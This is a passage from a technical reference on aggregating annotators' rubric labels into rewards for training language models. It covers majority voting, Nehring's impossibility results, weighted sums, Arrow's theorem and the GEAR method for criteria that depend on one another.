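|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Fail |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Fail |
| Annotator 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Fail |
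| Majority label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Pass |

Majority voting has rounded three shares of two-thirds up to 1 and rounded nothing down to compensate. It can also turn a unanimous pass into a fail. Suppose the pass mark is two criteria out of four, and the three annotators accept criteria 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4, respectively. Every annotator passes the response, but only criterion 1 has a majority, so the response fails under the pooled labels.

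The majority labels would have been the same if two annotators had accepted criteria 1, 2 and 3 and the third had accepted none. Two annotators would then have passed the response. A developer who pools each criterion separately has only the column totals, which don't show which labels came from the same person.

### Raising the bar for each criterion

The obvious remedy is to require more than a simple majority on each criterion. Nehring studies this for separable rules, which decide each criterion using only the labels for that criterion. He assumes that extra votes to accept a criterion never cause it to be rejected, and that the rule follows the annotators when they all agree on a criterion. The group's verdict comes from applying a decision function that everyone has accepted in advance, such as "at least three of four criteria met". Under this function, meeting an extra criterion never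 turns a pass into a fail. A separable rule is Pareto consistent with a decision function if it never overturns a unanimous verdict.

For a rubric that requires all *K* criteria, a high enough quota works. Suppose the group accepts a criterion only if the share of annotators who accept it is greater than *q*, where

$$q \ge 1 - \frac{1}{K}$$

If the group accepts every criterion, fewer than 1/*K* of the annotators reject each one. Even if no annotator rejects more than one criterion, those who reject one make up less than the whole panel. At least one annotator therefore accepts every criterion and passes the response, so the group can't pass a response that everyone fails. It also can't fail a response that everyone passes, because all the annotators would have accepted every criterion.

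With three criteria, more than two-thirds of the annotators have to accept each one, which means all of them on a panel of three. If a response had to meet all 20 criteria in the longest of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, more than 95% of the annotators would have to accept each one, so a single strict annotator on a panel of 20 or fewer could block any criterion.

Quotas also have to suit the rubric. If meeting any one of the *K* criteria is enough to pass, the condition is reversed and the quota can't be higher than 1/*K*. A developer can't use the same quotas for both kinds of rubric unless there are only two criteria.

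### Why no quota works for three out of four

When a rubric requires only some of its criteria to be met, the group needs high quotas to prevent undeserved passes and low quotas to prevent undeserved fails. For the same three annotators, the quota $t_k$ is the number who must accept criterion *k* before the group does.

To look for an undeserved pass, suppose every annotator accepts exactly two of the first three criteria and rejects criterion 4. Everyone fails the response with a score of 2. There are six acceptances, which can fall on the three criteria in any way that gives none of them more than three. If the thresholds add up to 6 or less, all three criteria can reach them, and the response passes. To prevent this, the developer needs

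$$t_1 + t_2 + t_3 \ge 7$$

and the same for any other three criteria.

To look for an undeserved fail, suppose every annotator accepts criteria 3 and 4 and exactly one of criteria 1 and 2. Everyone passes the response with a score of 3. There are three acceptances to share between criteria 1 and 2. If their thresholds add up to 5 or more, both criteria can fall short, which leaves a pooled score of 2. So the developer also needs

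$$t_1 + t_2 \le 4$$

and the same for any other pair. Adding up the inequalities for the three pairs among criteria 1, 2 and 3 counts each threshold twice, so the three thresholds can add up to at most 6. They also have to add up to at least 7, which is impossible.

Nehring derives a general version for panels of any size. If a response has to meet at least *L* of *K* criteria, the average quota $\bar q$ must satisfy

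$$1 - \frac{1}{L} \;\le\; \bar q \;\le\; \frac{1}{K - L + 1}$$

If a rubric requires three out of four criteria, the share of annotators needed to count a criterion as met would have to be at least two-thirds to preserve every unanimous fail and at most one-half to preserve every unanimous pass. The two limits are compatible only if the rubric requires one criterion, all of them, or two out of three. For two out of three, both limits are one-half, so simple majority voting works as long as the number of annotators is odd.

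Giving some annotators more say than others doesn't help. Nehring proved that for rubrics with four or more criteria and *L* strictly between 1 and *K*, the only Pareto consistent separable rule is a dictatorship, in which one annotator's labels settle every criterion. The proof first shows that a Pareto consistent rule for such a rubric must treat all criteria alike, and treat acceptance and rejection alike.

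Suppose a response passes if it meets at least three of four criteria. Call a set of annotators winning if it can get a criterion accepted when everyone else rejects it. To avoid overturning a unanimous verdict, any three winning sets must have a member in common. Otherwise, each set could accept a different one of the first three criteria while everyone rejected the fourth, and the response would pass although no annotator had accepted more than two criteria.

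Take a winning set that would lose if any one member left, and call one of its members Dana. Without Dana the set loses, so the annotators outside it, who now include Dana, must win. These two winning sets have only Dana in common, so every winning set includes Dana. The set of all annotators except Dana therefore loses, so Dana wins alone and Dana's labels decide every criterion.

Many rubrics produce a score instead of a pass or a fail. Suppose the score is the number of criteria met, and the only requirement is that the pooled score match the annotators' scores when they are all the same. Majority voting fails this requirement in the table above, where it turns three scores of 2 into a pooled score of 3. Nehring found that with more than two criteria, only a dictatorship meets even this requirement.

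### Rubrics that escape

Nehring's main theorem covers all rubrics in which meeting an extra criterion never hurts. If there are at least five criteria and no single one is necessary or sufficient for a pass, only a dictatorship is Pareto consistent. With fewer criteria there are a few exceptions. For example, majority voting is Pareto consistent for a rubric that passes a response if it meets both criteria in either of two pairs, such as "accurate and well sourced, or openly uncertain and helpful about where to look".

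Developers often make one criterion a gate, for example by requiring a response to be safe and to meet at least two of three other criteria. Suppose annotator 1 accepts only safety and accuracy, annotator 2 accepts only safety and clarity, and annotator 3 accepts accuracy and clarity but considers the response unsafe. All three annotators fail the response, but it passes when each criterion is decided by majority vote, because safety, accuracy and clarity each have two votes. The only anonymous separable rule that prevents this uses majority voting on the three other criteria and requires every annotator to accept safety. Some developers may want every annotator to have a veto on safety, but the rule would also give every annotator a veto on tone if tone were the gate.

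If the rubric behind the gate is itself one that only a dictatorship can handle, one annotator has to decide all the criteria behind it. The main cases are:

| Rubric | Separable rules that respect every unanimous verdict |
|---|---|
| All *K* criteria | For example, a quota of at least 1 − 1/*K* on each |
| At least 2 of 3 | Majority voting with an odd number of annotators |
| At least 3 of 4 | Dictatorship only |
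| Safe, and at least 2 of 3 others | Majority voting on the others, with a veto for every annotator on safety |
| Safe, and at least 3 of 4 others | One annotator decides the four others |
| Number of criteria met, out of 3 or more | Dictatorship only |

If the panel is large enough, rubrics made entirely of nested gates, with no such group of criteria at the centre, never force the developer to give anyone a veto. But the quotas can still be extreme. In Nehring's example of a nested rubric with six criteria, at least one quota must be at least 90% or at most 10%. A rubric that simply required all six criteria would need a quota of only 83%.

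### How often a reversal happens

The theorems show that reversals can occur, and a simple model gives a rough idea of how often. Suppose three annotators use the three-out-of-four rubric, and each accepts each criterion with probability 0.7, independently of all other judgments. Majority labels would then pass about 5% of the responses that all three annotators fail.

The problem is far worse when the list of required criteria is long. Suppose a response has to meet all ten criteria, and each of five annotators independently accepts each criterion with a probability of 0.8. A single annotator would pass about 11% of responses, but 55% would pass under the majority labels, because a majority is much less likely than an individual to reject any given criterion. The five annotators would unanimously fail about 57% of responses, and 42% of those would pass under the majority labels.

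These rates are probably too high for a typical dataset because real labels are not independent. A poor response tends to fail several criteria at once, and annotators who work from the same guidelines make similar judgments. Even so, the gap between the two examples suggests that developers should worry more about long checklists that require every criterion to pass than about short rubrics that allow some failures.

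### Panels of experts and unequal weights

A developer could instead ask doctors only about accuracy and safety specialists only about safety, but this makes the conflict easier to produce. Suppose a response must be both accurate and safe to pass, and one expert judges each criterion. The accuracy expert thinks the response is accurate but unsafe, and the safety expert thinks it is safe but inaccurate. Both would fail the response, but it passes because each expert's opinion counts only on their own criterion. This can happen with two people and two criteria, whereas majority voting needs at least three of each.

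Nehring takes this pattern from Dietrich and List. *A liberal paradox for judgment aggregation* shows that giving different people or groups the right to decide different questions generally conflicts with respecting unanimity. The conflict can disappear under special conditions, such as when the experts defer to each other. In the example, a safety expert who accepted the accuracy expert's opinion would have passed the response. Nehring proves that for any rubric in which meeting more criteria never hurts, panels with no members in common will overturn some unanimous verdict.

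In a milder version, everyone labels every criterion, but the labels of annotators who know more about a criterion get more weight. Suppose four annotators judge a response that must be both accurate and safe to pass. Annotator 1's label counts double on accuracy, and annotator 4's counts double on safety. Annotators 1 and 2 accept the response only on accuracy, and annotators 3 and 4 accept it only on safety. Each criterion gets three of five votes, so the response passes even though all four annotators failed it.

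A smaller extra weight still causes the problem if it changes which groups can win a vote. Nehring shows that if a group decides each criterion by weighted majority, a Pareto consistent rule must have the same winning groups for every criterion. Developers who weight annotators by expertise therefore have to accept some reversals of unanimous verdicts. This may be reasonable, since the accuracy expert's opinion on safety may be worth little, and an overall verdict based on it may not be worth much more.

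### Shades of truth

A yes-or-no label for the group seems crude when a third of the annotators disagree with it. The developer could instead record criterion 1 as two-thirds true. In the standard logics with degrees of truth, an "and" statement is as true as its least true part, and an "or" statement is as true as its truest part.

The verdict "at least three of four criteria are met" is true if all the criteria in some set of three are met. Its degree of truth is therefore the third-highest of the four shares. The shares for the response in the table are two-thirds, two-thirds, two-thirds and zero, so the verdict is two-thirds true. The response still passes if the pass mark is one-half.

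Nehring proves that this kind of logic never helps. A verdict is true enough to pass exactly when enough of the criteria are, so the result is the same as voting on each criterion with the pass mark as the quota. Adding the shares instead gives a score of 2, the same as each annotator's, but adding follows different rules from voting.

### Using the annotators' whole pattern of labels

A developer can guarantee that unanimous verdicts stand by giving up separability. Nehring's example is the maxmin rule, which considers every possible set of labels for the criteria and the verdict that follows from each. For each set, it counts how many annotators agree with each label and with the verdict, and takes the lowest count. It then chooses the set whose lowest count is highest. A set that contradicts a unanimous verdict has a lowest count of 0, while any annotator's own set has a lowest count of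 at least 1, because that annotator agrees with all of it. The rule therefore never overturns a unanimous verdict.

The maxmin rule correctly fails the response in the table. But seven sets of labels have a lowest count of 1, ranging from the annotators' own sets to one that rejects every criterion. So the developer learns that the response should fail, but not which criteria it failed to meet.

The rule can also let labels on one criterion change the group's view of another. Nehring illustrates this with seven judges in a case where damages require both duty and negligence. Here is what they accept at first, and after two of them have changed their minds about duty:

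| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judges 1 and 2 | Duty and negligence | Duty and negligence |
| Judges 3 and 4 | Negligence only | Negligence only |
| Judge 5 | Duty only | Duty only |
| Judges 6 and 7 | Duty only | Neither |
| Maxmin result | Duty only | Negligence only |

At first, majorities accept duty by 5 to 2 and negligence by 4 to 3, but only two judges would award damages. The rule resolves this inconsistency by overturning the narrowest majority, so the group rejects negligence. Some judges then change their minds about duty, and a majority now rejects it. The majority views are now consistent, so the group accepts negligence, although nobody has changed their mind about it. Nehring objects that the court's finding on negligence looks like a rationalization of a decision it had already made. A developer who trained a separate score for each criterion would have a similar complaint,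 because new labels for accuracy could alter the target for clarity.

Other rules that use the whole pattern don't necessarily respect unanimity. Choosing the set of labels with the most total support, for instance, respects it for some rubrics but not others. *Unanimity overruled* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2016) shows that settling linked questions one at a time by majority vote can also override a consensus.

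Sometimes the annotators' labels make a special rule unnecessary. List and Pettit describe groups whose members can be lined up so that, for every statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of people, the majority judgments match those of the person in the middle. Majority labels can't overturn a unanimous verdict in such a group, because the person in the middle shares it. Annotators who differ only in how strict they are form a line like this, since a lenient annotator accepts everything a stricter one does. A reversal requires annotators who are strict about different things, which a developer can check for in the labels.

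### Probabilities in place of yes-or-no labels

Some developers ask annotators how likely it is that a response meets a criterion. Nehring shows that probabilities lead to similar conflicts. In his example, two people are considering an investment and would share the profits equally. It returns ten times the amount invested if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if the chance of both happening is above 10%.

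| | First event | Second event | Both | Invest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | No |
| Investor 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | No |
| Pooled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |

Both investors expect to lose money, but averaging their estimates for each event raises the estimated chance of success to 25%. Nehring would defer to the investors here because the money is theirs, though not in every setting. The same thing would happen with a rubric that required two criteria if two annotators were each confident about a different one.

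The group could use the geometric mean instead, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together. Each event would then have a pooled probability of 0.3, and the chance of both would be 0.09, as the investors believe. But the pooled estimates no longer match the investors' beliefs if only one of the events has to happen. Each investor would put the chance of at least one at 0.91, while the pooled estimates would give only 0.51. If the investment needed a 90% chance of success, both investors would want to go ahead and the group would refuse.

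When success depends on more complicated conditions, every separable rule that treats people equally can contradict a unanimous verdict. Nehring considers six independent events in three pairs, where success requires both events in at least one pair. Suppose that for each event, one of three people gives a probability of 0.5 and the other two give 0.1. In one arrangement, each person's two high estimates fall on the same pair, and everyone puts the chance of success at about 26%. In another, each person's two high estimates fall on different pairs, and everyone puts it at about 11%. If the group needs a 20% chance, all three people say yes in the first arrangement and no in the second. But each event has the same three estimates in both, so the pooled probabilities are the same and the group has to give the same answer, which contradicts the unanimous verdict in one of the arrangements.

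Unlike in Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem, the members here share the same values, and disagreement about probabilities is enough to overturn their unanimous verdict. They could pool their estimates of overall success directly, which would give 9% for the original investment, but that figure would not follow from the group's estimate of 50% for each event. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* formalizes the alternative, in which a group first pools the probabilities of basic events and then uses them to constrain its other probabilities.

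### When criteria and verdicts can both count

Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, asked when a group can decide each premise separately and still respect unanimity about everything, including the conclusion. Their answer depends on how the judgments are connected. Call a set of judgments a minimal conflict if nobody could consistently hold all of them, but dropping any one would remove the inconsistency. With three or more people, only a dictatorship over the premises is possible if the following three conditions hold, and some other rule exists if any of them fails. The three-out-of-four rubric meets all of them:

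- At least one minimal conflict includes three or more judgments about criteria. Accepting criteria 1, 2 and 3 but failing the response is an example.
- In at least one minimal conflict, reversing two judgments about criteria removes the inconsistency. In the same example, rejecting criteria 1 and 2 does so.
- A chain of inferences connects every judgment about a criterion to every other, with help from other judgments along the way. If a response fails but meets criterion 2, then meeting criterion 1 implies that it doesn't meet criterion 3. If it passes, not meeting criterion 3 implies that it meets criterion 1.

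A two-out-of-three rubric doesn't meet the first condition, because each of its minimal conflicts involves only two criteria, so majority voting works. Mongin's later summary of the theorem leaves this condition out, but the two-out-of-three rubric shows that it is needed. A rubric that requires every criterion breaks the chain, because once a response has missed one criterion, it fails, and the verdict gives no information about the others. This makes high quotas possible.

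These examples take the rubric as given. If the annotators also vote on the rubric, even two criteria can be enough to overturn a unanimous verdict. Suppose the proposed rule is that a response passes if and only if it is accurate and safe. Annotator 1 thinks the response is both, but rejects the rule and fails it. Annotator 2 accepts the rule and thinks the response is accurate but unsafe. Annotator 3 accepts the rule and thinks the response is safe but inaccurate. Majorities accept accuracy, safety and the rule, so the response passes, although all three annotators failed it. Mongin draws the same contrast for the contract case, where the impossibility applies if the judges vote on the law but not if they only apply it. Involving annotators in writing a rubric may have other advantages, but developers should settle its rule before pooling the labels.

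Dietrich and Mongin also consider groups that may leave some questions open. If the three conditions hold, such a group doesn't need a dictator, but it can accept a judgment about a premise only when everyone in a fixed set of people shares it. A developer could include every annotator in this set. For the response in the first rubric table, the group would record that criterion 4 is not met and leave the other three blank. It could still record the unanimous fail, but it wouldn't have enough criterion labels to explain it.

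Another way out is to use a rubric that doesn't fully determine the verdict. Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Justifiable Group Choice*, imagine a journal editor who wants to follow the majority of three referees and justify the decision by their views on the paper. An incorrect paper must be rejected, a correct and original paper must be accepted, and a correct but unoriginal paper can be either accepted or rejected. The editor can take majority votes on correctness and on publication, and count the paper as original only if all the referees do.

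Requiring unanimity for originality and a majority for correctness never produces an inconsistency. If all the referees consider the paper original, their recommendations depend only on whether they think it is correct, so the majority on correctness matches the majority on the decision. If any referee considers it unoriginal, the editor counts it as unoriginal, and either decision is acceptable for a correct paper. If the paper is judged incorrect, the majority who found the error will also have recommended rejection. But any referee can prevent the paper from counting as original. Nehring and Puppe show that a group can avoid such vetoes, and still follow the majority on the decision, if the criteria can force only one outcome, either a pass or a fail. A list of disqualifying faults would meet this condition, provided that avoiding them all didn't guarantee a pass.

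A rubric may also leave the verdict open because it is incomplete. Nehring and Puppe describe a hiring rule that requires a candidate to do well on at least five of ten criteria, but the committee records only seven of them. A candidate who does well on two, three or four of the seven may or may not qualify, depending on the other three criteria. Where a rubric leaves out some of what annotators care about, a developer can also collect their overall verdicts and use those to set the reward in cases the recorded criteria leave open. The criterion labels would then only help to justify the reward in those cases.

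## What weighted sums of criterion scores preserve

Majority voting overturned unanimous verdicts in the previous section because it rounded each criterion's share of votes to a yes or a no. A developer can avoid the rounding by keeping the labels as numbers and averaging them. If the annotators also share one set of weights, it no longer matters whether the developer pools across annotators or across criteria first, and unanimous verdicts survive. They may not survive if annotators weigh the criteria differently, or if the credit for one criterion depends on another. (The examples and calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

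### When the order makes no difference

Suppose *n* annotators score a response on several criteria. Annotator *i* gives it a score of $v_{ik}$ on criterion *k*, and everyone accepts the weight $w_k$ for that criterion. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big(\sum_k w_k v_{ik}\Big) = \sum_k w_k \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_{ik}\Big)$$

because both sides add up the same terms. The left side is the average of the annotators' overall scores, and the right side applies the weights to the average score on each criterion. The first rubric table gave the fever response a median score of 0.85 or 1.00, depending on the order of pooling. With averages, the score is 0.83 either way.

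The equation also holds for the difference between two responses' scores. If every annotator's total is higher for A than for B, A's average lead is positive, so the pooled score is also higher for A. Similarly, if every annotator's total is below the pass mark, the pooled score, which is their average, is also below it. Nehring's impossibility results don't apply, because the group no longer has to accept or reject each criterion.

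Other ways of pooling numbers don't have this property. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), a judge model scores each response three times, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. The method takes the median score for each criterion and adds up the weighted medians. Suppose three criteria have equal weight, and the three runs score response A as (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Every run scores response B as (1, 1, 0.5). B wins 2.5 to 2 in each run, but A's medians are all 1, so A wins 3 to 2.5 after pooling. Medians do protect against a stray score, which may matter more when the scores are repeated attempts by one model.

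### When annotators weigh criteria differently

Now let each annotator have their own weights, $w_{ik}$. The developer averages the weights and the scores separately and multiplies the results. As with beliefs and values, this leaves out the covariance. Adding up the criteria gives

$$\sum_k \bar w_k \bar v_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k w_{ik} v_{ik} - \sum_k \mathrm{Cov}_i(w_{ik}, v_{ik})$$

where a bar means an average over annotators. The pooled score is the average overall score minus the covariances between weight and score. A covariance is positive if the annotators who care most about a criterion also tend to score the response highest on it.

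The gap can be large enough to reverse a unanimous verdict. In this example, the scores are A's lead over B:

| | Lead on accuracy | Lead on clarity | Weight on accuracy | Weight on clarity | Overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | +1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Annotator 2 | −3 | +1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Average, then multiply | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Each annotator prefers A by 1, but the pooled score favours B by 1. The covariance is 1 on each of the two criteria, and subtracting their sum from the annotators' margin gives the pooled margin, 1 − 2 = −1.

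This agreement is as fragile as the one about the piano. If annotator 1 accepted annotator 2's view of A's accuracy, they would prefer B by 3. So the developer may be right to overturn the verdict, depending on how much we can trust an annotator's scores on criteria they don't care about. The −3 is mostly noise if annotator 1 barely looked at clarity, but if both annotators judged both criteria carefully, the pooled score uses real evidence that each annotator's overall verdict left out.

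Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions With Multiple Criteria*, close the gap by making the group's score on each criterion a weighted average, in which each person's score counts in proportion to the weight that person gives the criterion. In the example, the accuracy score comes entirely from annotator 1 and the clarity score entirely from annotator 2. Both scores are +1, so A leads by 1. But this method gives the most influence over the accuracy score to the people who care most about accuracy, who may not know the most about it. The pooled accuracy score would also change if an annotator gave accuracy a different weight, even if nobody changed their accuracy scores.

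### Agreement on every criterion, opposite verdicts

Suppose instead that the annotators agree fully on how the responses compare on each criterion. In the fever case, they might all score response A, which advises seeing a doctor today, 0.4 higher on caution and 0.3 lower on convenience. Annotator 1 weights caution at 0.7 and convenience at 0.3, so A leads by 0.28 − 0.09 = 0.19. Annotator 2 reverses the weights, so A trails by 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09.

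The annotators' criterion scores are identical, so any measure of agreement on them would be perfect. But A wins only if caution has a weight above 3/7, or about 0.43, and the criterion labels contain no information about whether it should. Identical scores have no covariance with anything, so A's average lead is 0.05 regardless of the order of pooling. That lead still depends on who is on the panel, and with two more annotators like annotator 2, B would win by 0.02. High agreement on the criteria can therefore justify the individual scores without justifying their weighted sum.

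Baucells and Sarin think this situation is realistic, because independent experts could supply the scores and leave a committee to judge the relative importance of the criteria. They suggest compromising on a concrete trade-off. In their example, a marketing department would pay $10 million to launch a product six months earlier, a research department would pay only $5 million, and the two settle on $8 million.

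Concrete questions also help because a weight means little on its own. In their model, a weight is the value of moving from the worst level of a criterion to the best. Two annotators could both give caution a weight of 0.7 and still disagree if one imagines that the worst response lacks a disclaimer and the other imagines that it recommends a dangerous dose.

A committee can also go wrong by negotiating the weights one at a time. Baucells and Sarin give an example in which one person has weights of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) on three criteria and another has (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). The two people agree on 0.22 for the first criterion, which is 60% of the way from the first person's weight to the second's. The other two weights then have to be 60% of the way too, at 0.36 and 0.42.

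Suppose the two people had negotiated each weight separately and ended up with (0.22, 0.31, 0.47). Suppose also that both score a response 2.9 lower than its rival on the first criterion, 3.1 higher on the second and 0.9 lower on the third. Both prefer the response by 0.1 under their own weights, but it scores 0.1 lower than its rival under the negotiated weights.

### When the exact weights don't matter

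All annotators will prefer A to B overall, whatever positive weights they use, if they all judge A at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and if each annotator's overall rating rises with the score on every criterion. The second condition rules out features such as chattiness, which one annotator liked and another disliked.

With a long rubric, one response is rarely at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. If two responses each had an independent 50% chance of meeting each criterion, this would happen in about 25% of pairs with 7 criteria, 5% with 13 and 0.6% with 20. The real figures are probably higher, because a good response tends to do well on several criteria.

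Annotators can also reach the same verdict if they agree only on the order of importance. Number the criteria from most to least important, let $d_k$ be A's lead on criterion *k*, and let $D_k$ be the running total of the first *k* leads. With *K* criteria,

$$\sum_k w_k d_k = (w_1 - w_2)D_1 + (w_2 - w_3)D_2 + \dots + w_K D_K$$

The differences between weights are never negative, so B can't win if the running totals are never negative either. In the fever case, the running totals are 0.4 and then 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so everyone who thinks caution matters at least as much as convenience will prefer A. A developer could check this with a ranking of the criteria, which annotators can probably give more easily than exact weights.

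### Where developers get their weights

Most rubric methods apply the same weights to everyone, so the order of averaging doesn't matter. But annotators usually don't choose these weights. Gunjal and colleagues set theirs by hand, including a weight of 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall such as misinformation. They also tried a fixed list of generic criteria with equal weights, which did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

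Their most successful method asked a judge model for a single overall rating instead. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, this method scored up to a relative 31% higher than training on ratings from a judge without a rubric. Because each rating is an overall verdict, averaging the ratings of several judges would preserve any unanimous preference. However, the developer can no longer see how each judge weighed the criteria.

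Other methods derive the weights in different ways:

- *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives hard and soft criteria fixed weights, unless the rubric comes with its own.
- *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model on people's preferences to write whole rubrics, with weights of 5 for critical items, 3 or 4 for important ones, and 1 or 2 for optional ones.
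- *MetaRubric* sets starting weights by severity, then shifts weight during training towards the kinds of criteria that the model keeps failing. The same response can therefore earn a different reward later in training.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, describe equal weights as the common choice and show how they can fail. Under equal weights, an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France can lose to a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing. Their method asks a language model which criterion in each pair matters more, presenting every pair in both orders, and calculates the weights that best fit its judgments. If the judgments are too inconsistent, the model is asked to reconsider them. Compared with equal weights, this raised accuracy at predicting the preferred response by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points across six benchmarks. Asking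 a model for all the weights at once raised accuracy on four benchmarks and lowered it on two.

Better predictions don't resolve a disagreement about weights, though. Each benchmark pair has one recorded preference, so these tests can't show whether two groups would weigh the criteria differently. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in fields such as healthcare.

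A criterion's stated weight may not match its real influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between a judge model's average scores for responses that meet a criterion and for those that don't in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by this gap. If the gap is 20 points for accuracy and 5 for tone, equal weights give accuracy four times the influence of tone.

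Correcting the imbalance is difficult. When Fan and colleagues rescaled one judge's scores to make all the gaps equal, the share of response groups it ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies noise. Human annotators could have the same problem if they accept the same weights but one uses the whole scale when scoring caution while another stays near the middle. Averaging their scores before or after weighting would still give the same totals, but those totals might not reflect the weights the annotators had agreed to.

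### When criteria only rank the responses

If developers ask only which response is better on each criterion, they get a ranking for each criterion but no scores to multiply by weights. Arrow's theorem then applies when there are three or more responses, with criteria in place of voters.

Suppose the developer wants a rule that can turn any set of criterion rankings into an overall ranking. The rule must put A above B whenever every criterion does, and it must compare A with B using only how each criterion ranks those two against each other. Any rule that meets these requirements lets one criterion decide every comparison in which that criterion doesn't rank the two options equally.

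Counting which response wins on more criteria fails in a familiar way:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Caution | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

If A beats B on two criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, there is no overall ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, Kenneth May used this pattern in 1954 to explain why one person's preferences can form a cycle. A single annotator could therefore have this problem without disagreeing with anyone.

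The philosopher Susan Hurley objects to applying the theorem to moral values. A moral criterion, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a rule for weighing values doesn't have to work for every conceivable set of rankings. This objection seems weaker for rubrics, because a developer uses the same rule on thousands of prompts. Accuracy ranks any given set of responses in one way, but across those prompts, the rankings by accuracy and caution will agree, conflict and tie in many combinations.

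A dictatorial criterion might also be acceptable. A developer could rank responses by safety and use the other criteria only to break ties, which would satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions. For developers who don't want that, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to avoid Arrow's impossibility result by using more information than rankings contain.

One way to avoid Arrow's result is to use grades such as "good" and "poor". A rule can then rank responses by their median grade, if everyone who gives the grades means the same thing by them. For a rubric, "good" would have to mean the same for accuracy as for clarity. The other way is to use numerical scores, but Amartya Sen showed that these don't help unless they are comparable with each other. The weights in a rubric provide the comparison by setting how many points of convenience are worth a point of caution. Scores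 therefore avoid Arrow's result only if the developer can justify the weights.

### When one criterion depends on another

A weighted sum assumes that meeting a criterion is worth the same however the response does on the others. In the standard theory of choice with several criteria, an additive score requires preferential independence, which means that when two responses tie on some criteria, the level at which they tie doesn't affect which one is better. Sums meet this condition because the tied terms cancel out. With three or more criteria, preferential independence and some technical conditions guarantee that some additive score reproduces a person's ranking, but two criteria require a further condition.

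Training raises the average reward over all the responses a model might write, so the sizes of the differences between rewards matter as well as the ranking. The average of a weighted sum depends only on how often the model meets each criterion, so it can match people's preferences only if they don't care which criteria the model meets together in the same response. This condition, called additive independence, is stronger than the one needed for ranking alone.

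Here is how an annotator might value four responses to a medical question:

| | Cites evidence | Cites no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Facts right | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Facts wrong | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Citing evidence raises the score of a correct response by 0.4 but lowers the score of a wrong one by 0.1, perhaps because it makes the error more convincing. This violates preferential independence, because whether citing evidence helps depends on whether the response is correct. No weighted sum of the two criterion scores can therefore reproduce the ranking.

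If the annotator gave 0.2 to the wrong response with evidence, citing evidence would always help, and an additive score could rank all four responses correctly. But additive independence would still fail. Suppose one model meets both criteria half the time and neither the rest of the time, which the annotator values at 0.55 on average. Another model meets only the first criterion half the time and only the second the rest of the time, which the annotator values at 0.4 on average. A weighted sum gives both models the same average reward because each model meets each criterion half the time.

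Yang and colleagues describe a rubric with three criteria that all reward the same recommendation, so a response gets credit for it three times. Lower weights can fix this overlap, but they can't capture dependence between criteria, such as when the value of evidence depends on whether the facts are right.

Gunjal and colleagues ask for "self-contained" criteria, meaning that a judge can check each one in isolation. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, by Wolfe, explains this as requiring that criteria not depend on one another, which is a stronger demand. For example, a judge can check whether a response cites evidence without checking its facts, even though the citation may be worthless if the facts are wrong.

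Some developers therefore replace the sum with other rules. The survey *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026) describes one method that gives a reward only if a response meets every criterion, and another that checks the reasoning only after verifying the outcome. It concludes that complex interactions are hard to cover with hand-written rules like these.

### False credit and GEAR

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a more general solution in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. They use "false credit propagation" to describe cases where a criterion adds a reward or penalty without the condition that would justify it. For example, a flat sum might reward a response for using evidence when its facts are false, or penalize a response for omitting a medical disclaimer when it gives no medical advice.

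Their method is called GEAR, short for Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards. Before training, a language model reads the prompt and the rubric, and links "parent" criteria to the "child" criteria that depend on them. Each link has a retention factor, λ, which is the share of the child's score that survives if the parent criterion fails:

- A **weak prerequisite** has a factor of 0.6, because the child can still earn much of its credit without the parent.
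- A **strong prerequisite** has a factor of 0.2.
- An **activation** link has a factor of 0, because the child doesn't apply at all without the parent.

A judge model scores the response on each criterion from 0 to 1. GEAR treats these scores as probabilities and adjusts them, starting with the criteria that have no parents:

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

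Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion *i*, $\hat q_i$ is the adjusted score, and Pa(*i*) is the set of parents of *i*. The bracket is 1 if the parent certainly holds, so the child keeps its full score, and λ if the parent certainly fails. If a response scores 0.9 for using evidence but 0.1 for accuracy, which is a strong prerequisite (λ = 0.2), its evidence score drops to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.252.

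The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total of the positive weights. Setting every λ to 1 gives the ordinary flat sum. Setting λ to 0 and rounding the parents' scores to yes or no gives hard gating, in which a failed parent sets the child's score to zero.

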